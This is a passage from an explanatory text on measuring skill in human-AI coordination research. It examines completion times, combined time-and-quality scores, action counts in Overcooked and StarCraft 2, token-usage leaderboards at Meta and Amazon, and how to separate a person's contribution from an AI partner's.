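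The least and most experienced groups sometimes overlap too. Deravi and colleagues set time and score targets for each robotic training task, based on the surgeons' average time and median score. Three students who had never used the simulator met both targets for a task on their first try, one in dissection and two in sealing blood vessels. Deravi and colleagues suggest that success on these virtual tasks may not fully reflect the skills that robotic surgery requires.

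Coordination researchers recruit a group of volunteers, often online, and want to know which of them are more skilled. They rarely compare people as different as surgeons and students. To support using completion time, a study should therefore report how well time ranks people within a similar group, judged against a measure of skill other than years of experience.

### What happens to failed attempts

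A failed attempt has no completion time. If a surgeon breaks something and the simulator stops after 20 seconds, recording 20 seconds as the completion time would make the failure look like an excellent performance. Researchers therefore often leave failed attempts out of the average, as Deravi and colleagues did. This is reasonable, but the average then describes only successful attempts.

In the knot-tying task, completed attempts averaged 81 seconds for surgeons and 328 for students, a fourfold difference. These averages don't reflect the surgeons' higher failure rate. Four of the surgeons' ten attempts (40%) and three of the students' sixteen (19%) ended early because the person tore a virtual tower loose. With so few attempts, the difference in failure rates could be chance, and Deravi and colleagues mostly blame the simulator. Its virtual thread kept slipping off when surgeons wrapped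 it twice around the instrument, as most would in a real operation.

Excluding failed attempts can also make weak performers look almost as good as strong ones. In *Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill*, Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl (2019) gave five short Java tasks to 104 professional software developers in Poland and Ukraine. For each task, they divided the developers into quarters by their performance on the other four. The table compares the weakest and strongest quarters and gives median times for correct solutions only.

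| Task | Weakest quarter | Strongest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Extend a cash machine program | 23 min, 42% correct | 19 min, 83% correct |
| Extend a coffee machine program | 16 min, 83% correct | 10 min, 100% correct |
| Modify a laser controller | 14 min, 11% correct | 9 min, 59% correct |
| Write tests for a file-listing program | 15 min, 43% correct | 9 min, 95% correct |
| Repair and extend a lab-order system | 36 min, 7% correct | 32 min, 24% correct |

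The times differ by only four to six minutes on each task, while the share of correct solutions differs widely on most of them. On the cash machine task, the second-strongest quarter took 27 minutes, longer than the weakest quarter. Jørgensen and colleagues point out, in discussing how well developers predicted their own times, that such comparisons set the best 43% of the weakest quarter against nearly everyone in the strongest. If the other 57% had kept working until they had a correct solution, the weakest quarter's median time would probably have been much longer.

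One remedy is to rank every failure as slower than every success and take the median. This works if fewer than half of the attempts fail. When more than half fail, as in the weakest quarter on four of these five tasks, the success rate is more informative than any completion time.

### Scoring time and quality together

A more complete remedy is to give each attempt a single score that depends on both time and quality. The skill test that Jørgensen and colleagues used does this. Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå developed the test by having 65 professional developers from eight countries solve 19 Java tasks over two days, as they report in *Construction and Validation of an Instrument for Measuring Programming Skill* (2014).

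The test is based on a theory of learning in which practice makes a task more automatic, reducing both errors and time. Bergersen and colleagues therefore score errors and time together on each task, then infer a person's skill from the scores on many tasks.

The scores are cumulative, so to get a 2, a person must also meet the requirements for 1. In an invented example, a program that doesn't work scores 0, one that works scores 1, and one that works and took less than ten minutes scores 2. A broken program scores 0 whether the developer hands it in after three minutes or an hour. Speed counts only if the program works, so nobody can gain points by rushing and getting it wrong.

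To convert scores into skill, Bergersen and colleagues use a version of the Rasch model, whose simplest form is the equation for accuracy given earlier. Each step on the ladder has its own difficulty, δ. Among people who get either the score below a step or the score above it, the chance of getting the higher one is

P(higher score) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

where θ is the person's skill. Suppose that getting the program to work has a difficulty of −1, and doing it within ten minutes has a difficulty of +1. The chances of each score are then:

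| Skill (θ) | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 0 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| +1 | 6% | 47% | 47% |

The main uncertainty for weaker developers is whether the program will work, while stronger developers nearly always get it to work but may not finish in time. The score therefore relies on accuracy where people differ in accuracy, and on time where nearly everyone succeeds. This fits the earlier finding that time is most informative about skill on tasks people rarely get wrong.

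The rule doesn't remove the speed-accuracy trade-off. A careful developer who spends three extra minutes checking a program that already works may get 1 point instead of 2. Telling people the rule in advance would help, because they could choose their pace to suit it. The researcher also has to decide what counts as good work. According to Vice's *This Automated Tool for Judging Programming Ability Is Kind of Ominous*, the test uses yes-or-no questions about the code, such as whether it contains a particular structure. The article objects that this may reward knowledge of standard techniques more than creative problem-solving.

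Bergersen and colleagues report that the test scores correlated with other measures as theory predicts. The later study of 104 developers gives more detail, and the correlations are modest.

| Other measure | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|
| Company's grade (junior, intermediate or senior) | 0.14 |
| Years as a software developer | 0.28 |
| Self-rated programming skill | 0.29 |
| Years of programming in Java | 0.31 |
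| Confidence in knowing how to solve the tasks | 0.37 |

The companies' grades barely predicted developers' test scores. Senior developers earned about 20% more than intermediate ones, yet 26% of the senior developers scored in the lowest quarter on the test, about what we would expect if grades were unrelated to skill. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that grades, experience and self-ratings are poor ways to identify skilled programmers.

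That conclusion assumes that the test is the better measure. A low correlation could equally mean that the test doesn't measure something companies value, such as the ability to work without supervision. This version also had only five tasks instead of the original 19, so luck affects the scores more. The test's correlations with experience are about as large as those for plain completion time on the endoscopy simulator. That comparison is unfair to the test because the endoscopy sample included people with no experience, while every developer in this study already wrote Java for a living. Comparing test scores with later performance on real projects would give more convincing evidence than these correlations.

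A coordination researcher could use the same kind of rule in a solo round before people meet their AI partner. A player might get 0 points for failing to deliver the right soup, 1 for delivering it and 2 for delivering it within 40 seconds, with several different kitchens to reduce the effect of luck. The researcher would need to test the time limit on a few players first. The robotic simulator's built-in score also combines time with errors, but Deravi and colleagues found that most people got full marks for time however fast they were. The time limits were evidently too generous to distinguish surgeons from students, so the team had to add completion time back as a separate target.

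## Counting actions

A log of play also shows how much a person did, and researchers sometimes treat a busy player as a skilled one. An *activity count* is the number of logged actions of some kind, and it can take several forms:

- A **raw count** includes every move, click or key press.
- A **productive count** includes only actions that advance the task, such as putting an onion in a pot.
- A **rate** divides either count by time, as in actions per minute.

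Counting all actions and counting only productive ones can rank players differently. Suppose two cooks play the same three-minute round. One makes 300 actions, 30 of them productive, and the other makes 200, 40 of them productive. The first cook has more actions per minute (100 against 67), but the second got more done. The first cook may have been lost, or may just have been pacing while a soup boiled.

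In Overcooked-AI, a raw action count is a very poor measure of skill. It is the number of time steps in which the player did anything, so someone who walks in circles for the whole game gets the highest possible count.

Counting only productive actions avoids this problem, but someone has to decide which actions are productive. Putting an onion in a pot is clearly productive if an order needs it, but stepping out of a partner's way is harder to classify.

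### Productive actions in Overcooked! 2

Bishop and colleagues devised a productive count for CHAOPT, which uses the commercial game Overcooked! 2 to study teams of people and autonomous systems. The game's kitchens are more chaotic than those of Overcooked-AI. Fires break out, players fall into chasms and lose five seconds, and some kitchens change their layout during play. The researchers calculated five measures from each game.

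| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Game score | Value of the orders served, plus tips, minus a penalty for failed orders |
| Productive chef actions | One for each ingredient prepared, each ingredient plated and each plate served, plus one each for delivering dirty dishes, washing them and putting clean ones on a table |
| Seconds per action | Average time to complete one productive action |
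| Team expertise score | Game score divided by the score that earns four stars on that level |
| Chef role contribution | Participant's share of the pair's productive actions, minus the partner's share |

Suppose a pair completes 50 productive actions in 150 seconds, with the participant doing 30 of them, and scores 400 points on a level where four stars require 1,000. The pair averages 3 seconds per action and has an expertise score of 0.40. The participant's role contribution is their 60% share of the actions minus their partner's 40%, or +20 percentage points.

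Bishop and colleagues planned to compare playing with a person in the same room, a person elsewhere, and a supposed AI, which was really a researcher in another room speaking through a voice-changing app. The pandemic cut the study short after nine novices had taken part, seven beside a human partner and one in each of the other conditions. The analysis of play covers eight participants on the first three levels. Nobody played with a real AI, so the study is a very small test of whether the measures work for pairs of people.

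Pooling easy and hard levels is one weakness of the 0.84 correlation between productive actions and game score. Another is that productive actions are the steps that earn points. If every order takes eight of them and earns 40 points, a pair that serves five orders has 40 actions and 200 points, and a pair that serves ten has 80 actions and 400 points. The two measures would correlate perfectly whether the second pair was more skilled or just had an easier kitchen. In the real game, the correlation is below 1 partly because of tips, failed orders and unfinished dishes.

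Pooling the levels could even produce the whole correlation by itself. Suppose differences between levels made up 84% of the variation in each measure, and the level averages of the two measures were perfectly correlated. The pooled correlation would then be 0.84 even if, within each level, the pairs who took more actions scored no higher.

The correlation of −0.95 between productive actions and seconds per action is even less informative, because the second measure is nearly the reciprocal of the first. More useful evidence would be a finding that players with higher counts also do better on a separate measure of skill when they all play in the same kitchen with equally good partners.

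### What the expertise score and role contribution add

Raw scores fell across the three levels, but the expertise score, which divides the raw score by each level's four-star target, was higher on the third level (0.49) than on the second (0.37). Bishop and colleagues suggest that players were improving while the levels got harder, so their progress didn't show in the raw scores. That's plausible, but the third level's target may also have been more lenient. Pairs had more practice on the third level by the time they passed it, too, because they had to earn three stars before moving on and made an average of 2.8 attempts, compared with 1.2 on the second.

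The correlation of 0.17 between the expertise score and the raw score is very imprecise. Judging by the published significance levels, the researchers appear to have computed such correlations over 24 results, three from each of eight pairs. Those results aren't independent, but even if they were, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. So the study can't show that the two scores are unrelated, but it gives no reason to treat them as interchangeable.

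Participants' role contribution rose across the levels and correlated at 0.49 with the expertise score. Bishop and colleagues take this as a sign that the teams did better because the novices were contributing more. However, the third kitchen was split between two rafts on a river, and the participant usually got the raft with most of the equipment for cooking, plating and serving. Almost anyone on that raft would have had a high count. Both measures were highest in that kitchen, which could explain much of the correlation. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate a player's ability from the effect of the layout.

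Role contribution also depends on the partner. If the partner in the earlier example completes 10 productive actions instead of 20, the participant's contribution rises from +20 to +50, even though the participant still completes 30. Counts of the dishes each partner delivered can mislead in a similar way.

A player's action count leaves out some of the most cooperative actions, such as throwing an ingredient to a partner or setting one down where the partner will need it. A player who does this often may make the partner look more skilled. The count also leaves out mistakes such as throwing away food, ruining a dish or falling into a chasm. Bishop and colleagues recommend counting both kinds of action and measuring how efficiently players move around the kitchen.

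They also counted communication, although they had usable data from only four participants. Players averaged 4.5 communications in the raft kitchen and 12.3 two levels later, so the amount of talk also varied with the level. What people said may be a better clue to skill than how much they talked. The skilled partners offered information without being asked more than the novices did (a ratio of 0.50 against 0.21). But the partners were deliberately playing helpfully, and a novice who doesn't know the rules has little information to offer.

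### Which logged measures predict rank in StarCraft 2?

Competitive games provide a fairer test of activity counts, because each player acts alone and has a rank to compare the count with. StarCraft 2 is a war game in which players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy the opponent's headquarters. Players don't take turns, so those who give orders faster have a large advantage. The map is much bigger than the screen, so players constantly move their view around it.

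Thompson, Blair and colleagues (2013), in *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool*, collected one recorded game from each of 3,360 players. The average game contained 1,635 moves per player, compared with about 40 in chess. The players included members of six leagues (Bronze, Silver, Gold, Platinum, Diamond and Masters) and 55 professionals whose tournament games were available online. The researchers took 15 measures from each game, including actions per minute, how often players used keyboard shortcuts, and how many workers they produced to gather resources.

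They then trained statistical classifiers to tell which of two leagues a player belonged to. Neighbouring leagues overlapped so much that the classifiers did poorly, so the main comparisons are between leagues two steps apart. The table compares each classifier's accuracy with that of always guessing the larger league. The last column gives the share of wrong guesses the classifier avoided.

| Leagues compared | Always guessing the larger | Classifier | Errors avoided |
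|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze and Gold | 78% | 82% | 20% |
| Silver and Platinum | 70% | 78% | 27% |
| Gold and Diamond | 59% | 79% | 48% |
| Platinum and Masters | 57% | 81% | 55% |
| Diamond and professional | 94% | 97% | 49% |
| Bronze and professional | 75% | 99% | 94% |

The logged measures contain information about skill. But even with all 15 measures and more than a thousand moves per game, the classifier put about one player in five in the wrong league for most pairs of leagues two steps apart. Some of these errors come from having only one game per player, and some from the leagues, which the researchers describe as an imperfect guide to skill. An Overcooked study with a few short rounds per person has much less data, and its volunteers may be closer in skill than Bronze and Gold players are.

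To see which measures mattered, the researchers calculated how much worse each classifier did when they shuffled one measure's values among the players. They also included a column of random numbers, and treated a measure as useful only if it clearly mattered more than the random numbers. Twelve measures passed this test in at least one of the five main comparisons, but only six in all five.

The most consistent predictor was the delay between moving the view to a new place and taking the first action there, which averaged 0.72 seconds. It ranked first or second in the first four comparisons in the table. Between Diamond players and professionals, it dropped to fourth, behind actions per minute and two measures of shortcut use. The rate at which players produced workers helped distinguish the lower leagues but not Diamond players from professionals. Thompson and colleagues think that by Diamond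 level, players produce workers almost automatically, so their rates no longer differ much.

A count that works for beginners may not work for strong players. Validating "onions delivered per minute" on people new to Overcooked doesn't show that it also correctly ranks people who have played for months.

In the comparison between Bronze players and professionals, the use of shortcuts to select units ranked well above the delay before acting. Yet the delay was the better predictor in every run of the first four comparisons, which cover most of the range between those extremes. We saw earlier that comparing experts with beginners can make a measure look stronger than it is. Here it would also have led researchers to prefer the wrong measure.

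The professionals' games came from a major tournament, while everyone else's came from ordinary online play, so the professionals' results may reflect high stakes as well as skill. The study also can't show that acting faster makes anyone better at the game.

### The delay between looking and acting

Later studies examined what the players' speed consists of. According to one theory, experts are fast because they have practised some sequences of actions so often that they can perform each as a single unit, much as a typist types a common word. If so, a researcher might measure skill by counting such sequences. Thompson, McColeman and colleagues (2019) tested this theory in *Classic motor chunking theory fails to account for behavioural diversity and speed* by sorting StarCraft 2 actions into seven types and finding sequences that occurred more often than they would by chance.

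Better players used more of these sequences, but the sequences made up about the same proportion of their actions as of weaker players' actions. The sequences also seemed to save little or no time. Better players were faster at everything, and their sequences of actions were more varied. This is a problem for any measure that credits players for repeating a standard routine.

In *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport*, Thompson, O'Camb and colleagues (2023) used the delay between looking and acting as their main measure of performance, after correcting for the player's faction. Players choose one of three factions, each with its own units and buildings, and Zerg players have shorter delays than other players in the same league. Without the correction, a Zerg player would look more skilled than an equally ranked opponent.

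The researchers used 3,307 games from the earlier data to calculate the typical delay in each league, separately for Zerg and for the other two factions. This let them convert any delay into a league level from 1 (Bronze) to 8 (professional). A similar correction could help with roles in a cooperative kitchen, where the person beside the pot may have more to do than the person fetching dishes. But it would need many games from people of known skill, and a new correction for each kitchen and partner.

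The researchers then tracked players through a major update that added seven new units to the game. They expected performance to drop, but found no clear change among the 32 players with enough games before and after. They conclude that skill carried over well, but the delay may not capture everything that changed. A player who doesn't know how to fight the new units may still give orders as quickly as before. The delay may therefore measure quick perception and control of the game better than it measures strategy.

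A measure that depends on where players look would be harder to use in Overcooked-AI than in StarCraft 2. StarCraft 2 players have to move the screen to look around, so the log records where they look. An Overcooked-AI player sees the whole kitchen at once, so a researcher would need an eye tracker to know when the player had noticed an empty pot.

### Counting tokens at work

The players in these studies had no reason to care about their counts. In 2026, by contrast, staff at some technology companies competed over how many *tokens* they used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write.

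A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that tracked token use among more than 85,000 staff. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that it listed the top 250 users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million per employee. The top user consumed 281 billion tokens, which would have cost over $1.4 million at the prices Munis used.

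That top total averages more than 100,000 tokens a second, day and night. No one could read or write that fast, so nearly all of the tokens must have come from automated AI agents. A token count this high mostly reflects how many agents a person runs and for how long. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard's creator took it down two days after the press reported on it.

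Amazon wanted four in five of its developers to use AI every week, according to TechRadar's *Amazon workers are apparently 'tokenmaxxing' AI platforms to hit arbitrary usage targets*. In May, the Financial Times reported in *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* that employees were automating unnecessary work so that managers would see them using AI more. Amazon had told staff that token counts wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several employees said they still worried that managers were watching the counts, according to Roytburg (2026) in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. Amazon closed an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank, also in May.

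Roytburg connects the episode to *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. The law applies when people can raise the number without improving what it is meant to measure. A high token count may be a sign that someone has found many good uses for AI, but once people care about the count, it also reflects how willing they are to pad it.

Using tokens for show can quickly make token counts a worse measure of skill. Suppose the tokens people use for real work correlate at 0.5 with their skill. They then add tokens for show, in amounts unrelated to skill and with three times the variance of the real ones. The correlation between total tokens and skill falls to 0.25, although nobody's skill has changed. If less skilled people add more of these tokens, perhaps because they feel less secure, the correlation could disappear or become negative.

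There is still a case for rewarding use, since someone who never tries a tool can't become good at it. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was 5 to 10 times more productive. But one example, of an engineer Bosworth already considered his best, isn't enough to show that heavy use is generally a sign of skill, and Meta, like Amazon, has a large financial stake in the success of AI.

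Amazon addressed the problem in guidance to its software engineers in October. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, calls counts of tokens and code changes "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. Trying to use more tokens raises costs, and trying to write more lines of code makes software unnecessarily complicated. Terkowitz would prefer to judge people by long-term results, but these take time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends.

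Even so, Terkowitz doesn't want to drop the counts, because Amazon has found that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". As part of the reason, Terkowitz says that the teams that have embraced AI most have become more productive. This could well be true, but it wouldn't necessarily make the count a good guide to individuals. A team with a lot of work to do will probably use more tokens and finish more projects, even if its engineers are no better than those on other teams.

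Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that Terkowitz also encourages managers to look at the people in the top and bottom tenths of AI use. Managers should find out whether heavy users' output has risen along with their use, and ask why light users use AI so little, since an engineer may have good reasons for not using it on a particular job. In effect, this checks usage counts against other evidence at the two extremes, where the counts are most likely to mislead because heavy users may be padding their use and light users may be exercising good judgment.

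Goodhart's law is less of a worry in most coordination experiments, because people don't know what the researcher is counting. It matters if the researcher pays people by the count or shows it on the screen. A player who learns that chopping counts as productive can chop vegetables that nobody has ordered. An AI partner that adapts to the count could cause the same problem, because if it takes over the work whenever a player seems slow, some players will learn that doing less gets them more help.

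### Counting good habits in conversations with AI

Researchers could count behaviours that suggest people use AI well, rather than how much they use it. *The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) looks for 11 such behaviours in thousands of conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They include questioning the AI's reasoning and pointing out missing context.

The behaviours come from a framework that professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed with Anthropic. It lists 24 behaviours of competent AI users, but only 11 are visible in a chat. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less likely to check for errors* notes that the other 13 include some that Anthropic considers among the most important, such as being open about AI's role when sharing work. Someone who checks the AI's answer against a textbook gets no credit, because the check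 leaves no trace in the chat.

According to PYMNTS's *Classrooms Turn AI Into a Lesson in Collaboration*, Anthropic records each behaviour only as present or absent, and acknowledges that its sample probably contains many early adopters. One advantage of yes-or-no scoring over counting tokens is that repeating a behaviour doesn't raise the score. But this method scores a sharp objection to the AI's reasoning the same as a pointless one.

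*The AI Fluency Index* covers 9,830 conversations from January 2026. In about 86% of them, people built on the AI's earlier answers instead of accepting the first one. Those conversations showed an average of 2.67 fluency behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest. People who asked follow-up questions were also 5.6 times as likely to question the AI's reasoning.

This may mean that people who keep working on an answer are more skilled, but it may also partly reflect the length of the conversation. If there is a 5% chance that a person questions the AI's reasoning in any given message, the chance that they do so at least once is 5% in a one-message conversation and about 40% in a ten-message one. A person with a simple question may have needed only one message. Comparing conversations of the same length about similar tasks would help separate these explanations.

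The index's link to skill rests on the judgment of the people who designed the framework, since Anthropic describes the 11 behaviours as ones that "we take to represent AI fluency". The finding about back-and-forth shows that some of the behaviours tend to occur together, which is evidence of consistency. But people could consistently do all of these things and still produce poor work.

Another Anthropic study, the *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), suggests successful responses as a possible criterion. It found that people who had used Claude for longer were more likely to get them, and also attempted higher-value tasks. Researchers could check whether people who show more of the 11 behaviours succeed more often than others with the same experience and similar tasks. A stronger test would have experts grade the finished work without seeing the conversation, so that an impressive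 conversation couldn't raise the grade of poor work.

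## Team results: how much is the person's and how much the AI's

Unlike an action count, a team score combines the work of both players. Suppose Ana and a strong AI score 110 points in a cooking game, with 70 from the AI, while Ben and a weak AI score 95, with 40 from the AI. Ben contributed 55 points and Ana contributed 40, but a researcher who labels people by team score would call Ana the better player.

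| | Team score | AI's contribution | Person's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 110 | 70 | 40 |
| Ben | 95 | 40 | 55 |

If the AIs had contributed 60 and 50 instead, Ana would be ahead 50 to 45. Both cases fit the same two team scores, so we can't tell from them who is better unless we know how much each AI contributed.

Those shares are hard even to define. One method is to let the AI play alone and credit the person with the rest of the team's score. If Ana and her AI score 110 together and the AI scores 70 alone, Ana adds 40. But if we start with Ana instead, and she scores 25 alone, the AI adds 85. The two additions total 125, which is 15 more than the team scored, because this method credits both partners with the 15 points that neither could have earned alone. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone, it would credit each partner with the whole score.

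### Giving everyone the same partner

The gap between Ana's AI and Ben's is modest compared with some real ones. For *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) had 36 university students play Overcooked with four kinds of AI agent. In one kitchen, teams averaged 76 points with the best agent and 23 with the worst. Differences between the people can't explain much of that gap, because each person played with many agents. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) describe a trial round followed by 16 rounds, each with a different AI, in an extended version of the paper.

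Giving everyone the same AI partners would make a comparison of people fairer, since nobody would get an easier set. Zhang and colleagues had each participant play one game with each of six AIs, in random order, though they did this to compare the AIs.

A capable AI can hide differences between people by doing whatever they leave undone. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* describes a study in which 23 people each played 20 rounds in the Cramped Room kitchen with the same unchanging AI. The number of dishes each person and the AI delivered together showed no clear change across rounds. The number rose steadily for 18 pairs of people who played without an AI.

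The people with an AI partner were probably learning too. According to the researchers, the AI could do most of the work by itself, so its partner's progress made little difference to the team score. Anyone judging by that score alone would conclude that these people had learned nothing from 20 rounds of practice.

This explanation seems incomplete, because the mixed pairs still had plenty of room to improve. Two copies of the AI delivered about 7.5 dishes a round, far more than a person and the AI did. The AI had trained only with copies of itself, so it may not have been able to use what its human partner had learned. The comparison with human pairs is also imperfect, since the researchers recruited the two groups separately.

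People delivered a growing share of the dishes, but that does not by itself show that they became more skilled. Whoever carries the soup over the last few tiles gets credit for the delivery, even if the partner did everything else. People may have become better cooks, or they may just have come to prefer serving soup to fetching onions. Their pay may also have encouraged them to deliver more, because they earned a bonus of three cents per dish and some may have thought that only their own deliveries counted.

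The same researchers had people play a simple volleyball game against either an AI or another person. They used rally length as a proxy for skill, since a long rally requires players who can keep the ball in the air. Rallies against the AI lasted longer than rallies between people. The longest was 1,169 time steps against the AI and 538 between two people, while two AIs often reached the limit of 3,000. The rallies against the AI were longer because it rarely missed, not because facing it made people better at volleyball.

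### Measuring how much partners rely on each other

A team score also doesn't show whether the partners worked together. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, a loop around a central counter, one cook can pass onions across the counter to the other, or each can walk around the loop and make soups alone.

Biswas and colleagues measure cooperation by checking whether one partner's action makes a later action by the other possible. They describe each action by the facts that must be true before it and the facts that it changes. Putting an onion on a counter makes it true that an onion is there, and picking it up requires this to be true. If one partner puts the onion down and the other picks it up, the two actions form an *interdependence*. They call it *constructive* if it meets two conditions:

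- The object contributes to the goal, as when the onion ends up in a soup that the team delivers.
- The object doesn't go round in a circle. The giver never gets it back in the same state, and the receiver hadn't already held it in that state.

A program can count these handovers from a log of the game. The researchers tested four agents, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, which had all learned to score highly with a varied set of artificial partners. The table gives their average results with people.

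| AI partner | Counter Circuit: score | Counter Circuit: constructive handovers | Forced Coordination: score | Forced Coordination: constructive handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

Scores and handovers correlated at 0.81 in Forced Coordination but at only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reliable sign of cooperation only where the task requires it.

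In Forced Coordination, the kitchen's layout makes the number of handovers depend almost entirely on the number of soups. One cook can reach the onions and dishes, and the other can reach the pots and the serving counter, so every soup takes four handovers, three for the onions and one for the dish. If a soup earns the usual 20 points, the pair makes one handover for every five points. Dividing the four scores by five gives 11.4, 8.8, 12.1 and 7.1, almost exactly the handover counts in the table.

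The Counter Circuit result is more informative, and tests without people support it. Two copies of COLE playing together scored 120 there, as did two copies of HSP, but the COLE pair made 10.2 constructive handovers and the HSP pair made 1.8. With human models as partners, COLE made more handovers than HSP (7.5 against 4.5) but scored lower (100 against 160), so a team can cooperate more and still score less.

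The study also shows how an AI can waste a person's efforts. Biswas and colleagues counted how often people did something that their partner could build on, such as putting an onion on the counter. In Counter Circuit, the agents missed 70% to 98% of these opportunities, depending on the agent. The researchers also paired each agent with a scripted cook that only passed onions across the counter. Two of the agents, HSP and FCP, ignored every onion, and their teams scored zero. A person who tried the same sensible plan with either agent would look very unskilled if judged by the team's score.

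Counting handovers misses much of what good partners do. Two cooks who use different pots and stay out of each other's way may be cooperating well without passing each other anything. A player who puts an onion on the counter may also have wanted to get rid of it, not pass it. The number of handovers depends on both partners, as the score does, so it can't show which partner is more skilled. The number of opportunities a person creates is closer to an individual measure, but nobody has yet shown that better players create more of them.

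### Testing people alone

The simplest way to keep the AI's work out of a person's skill label is to test the person alone. Nakae and Inaba (2025) did this in *Task Proficiency-Aware Dialogue Analysis in a Real-Time Cooking Game Environment*, using a harder cooking game in which players also chop ingredients and lose points when an order expires. Their dataset, OverCookedChat, contains games between two people who could talk to each other. No AI took part, but the same solo test would work before a game with an AI, and the researchers hope to use the data to design AI partners that adapt to a person's skill.

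The 54 participants first practised alone for 200 seconds. They then cooked alone for 100 seconds in a different kitchen, and their score became their proficiency label. After that, each person was due to play four 100-second games in four more kitchens, with a new partner each time. The final dataset contains 111 games. (Four games each for 54 people would make only 108, so either some people played extra games or one of the figures is wrong.)

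This test takes five minutes, including practice, and everyone plays alone in the same kitchen, so no partner affects their score. Scores varied widely, with some people above 100 and nine below zero. Changing partners also helps, because a person's average over four games depends less on any one partner. Statistical models can use these changes to separate people's contributions.

Nakae and Inaba also examined what was associated with a high team score, after adjusting for differences between kitchens. They used rank correlations, which compare people's order on two measures instead of their exact values.

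| Measure | Correlation with team score |
|---|---|
| "My partner adjusted to me" (rating) | 0.46 |
| "We divided roles appropriately" (rating) | 0.45 |
| Number of interactions by the pair | 0.42 |
| "I adjusted to my partner" (rating) | 0.32 |

An interaction is any action other than moving or waiting, such as picking up an ingredient or using a pot. The correlation of 0.42 is modest given that nobody can serve a dish without interactions. It also covers both players together, so it isn't evidence that the busier player is the better one. People gave their ratings straight after each game, when those who had just done well may have felt more generous towards their partners.

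### How far to trust a 100-second test

A hundred seconds is a short time to measure a lasting ability, because one burnt dish or expired order may noticeably change the result. If two solo rounds by the same people correlated at 0.5, the average of four rounds would have a reliability of 0.8, by the formula for Cronbach's alpha given earlier. The three extra rounds would add only five minutes per person.

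The uncertainty matters because Nakae and Inaba sorted pairs by the difference between the partners' solo scores. They called a difference of up to 20 points low (36 games), one of more than 20 and up to 85 medium (35 games), and one above 85 high (40 games). They appear to have chosen the cut-offs to make the groups about equal in size, so a "low" difference is low only relative to this sample.

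Luck can easily move a pair from one group to another. If luck alone gave each person's solo score a standard deviation of 30 points, two equally skilled people would differ by 34 points on average and would land in the low-difference group only 36% of the time. The real effect of luck could be smaller or larger, and a second solo round would have shown its size.

The researchers used these groups to study which kinds of talk went with high team scores. When the partners' solo scores were far apart, pairs who made more requests scored higher. This makes sense if the stronger player needs to tell the weaker one what to do, or if the weaker one needs to ask for help.

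Nakae and Inaba then split the low-difference group at the median of the partners' combined solo scores, to separate pairs of strong players from pairs of weak ones. Among the strong pairs, those with more requests tended to score lower. They suggest that frequent instructions may disrupt experts who already know what to do.

The reported subgroup sizes don't add up. The paper lists 23 strong pairs and 17 weak ones, 40 in total, but the low-difference group has only 36. A median split of 36 should also produce two groups of about 18. The high-difference group has 40, so the researchers may have split the wrong group, or the paper may contain a misprint. The finding about expert pairs is doubtful until someone checks the sizes against the published data.

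The subgroups are also too small for the analysis. Nakae and Inaba estimated the effects of seven kinds of talk from 23 games in one subgroup and 17 in the other. No kind of talk had a clear effect among the weak pairs, which may be because there were so few games. The estimated effect of apologies was larger among the weak pairs (−0.65) than among the strong pairs (−0.39), but was statistically significant only among the strong pairs. The researchers suggest instead that the weak pairs' poor basic skills outweighed anything they said.

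A better solo test would fix the noise but still measure only solo skill. The weak correlation between solo and collaborative ability reported earlier (0.34) suggests that some strong solo cooks will be mediocre partners. Solo scores are most useful as a starting point. If two people have the same solo score and play with the same AIs, a lasting difference in their team scores is some evidence that one is the better partner.

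### When AI help hides what a person can do

The same problem arises when an AI helps with one person's work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes what people produce with AI from what they can do once it is gone. Records of AI use show what people produced, but usually not whether they could have done it alone. Experiments can test this by taking the AI away.

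In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles in which people had to put six objects in order using five clues. The 124 participants worked for about 8 minutes without AI, then for 20 minutes in which some of them could ask an AI for help, then without AI again. The simulated AI was always right, and each request revealed the position of one object. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle, and each request deducted 0.1 points in the low-cost group and 0.18 in the high-cost group.

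The researchers measured performance as correctly placed objects per minute. The table shows how much each group improved between the first and last phases, along with its average time per puzzle in the last phase.

| Group | People | Gain in correct objects per minute | Time per puzzle at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| High-cost AI | 39 | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Low-cost AI | 43 | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

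Everyone improved, but people with low-cost AI help seem to have improved least. The evidence is weak. The difference between the low-cost group and the group without AI had a *p*-value just under 0.10 in a one-sided test, which considers only differences in the expected direction. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.20.

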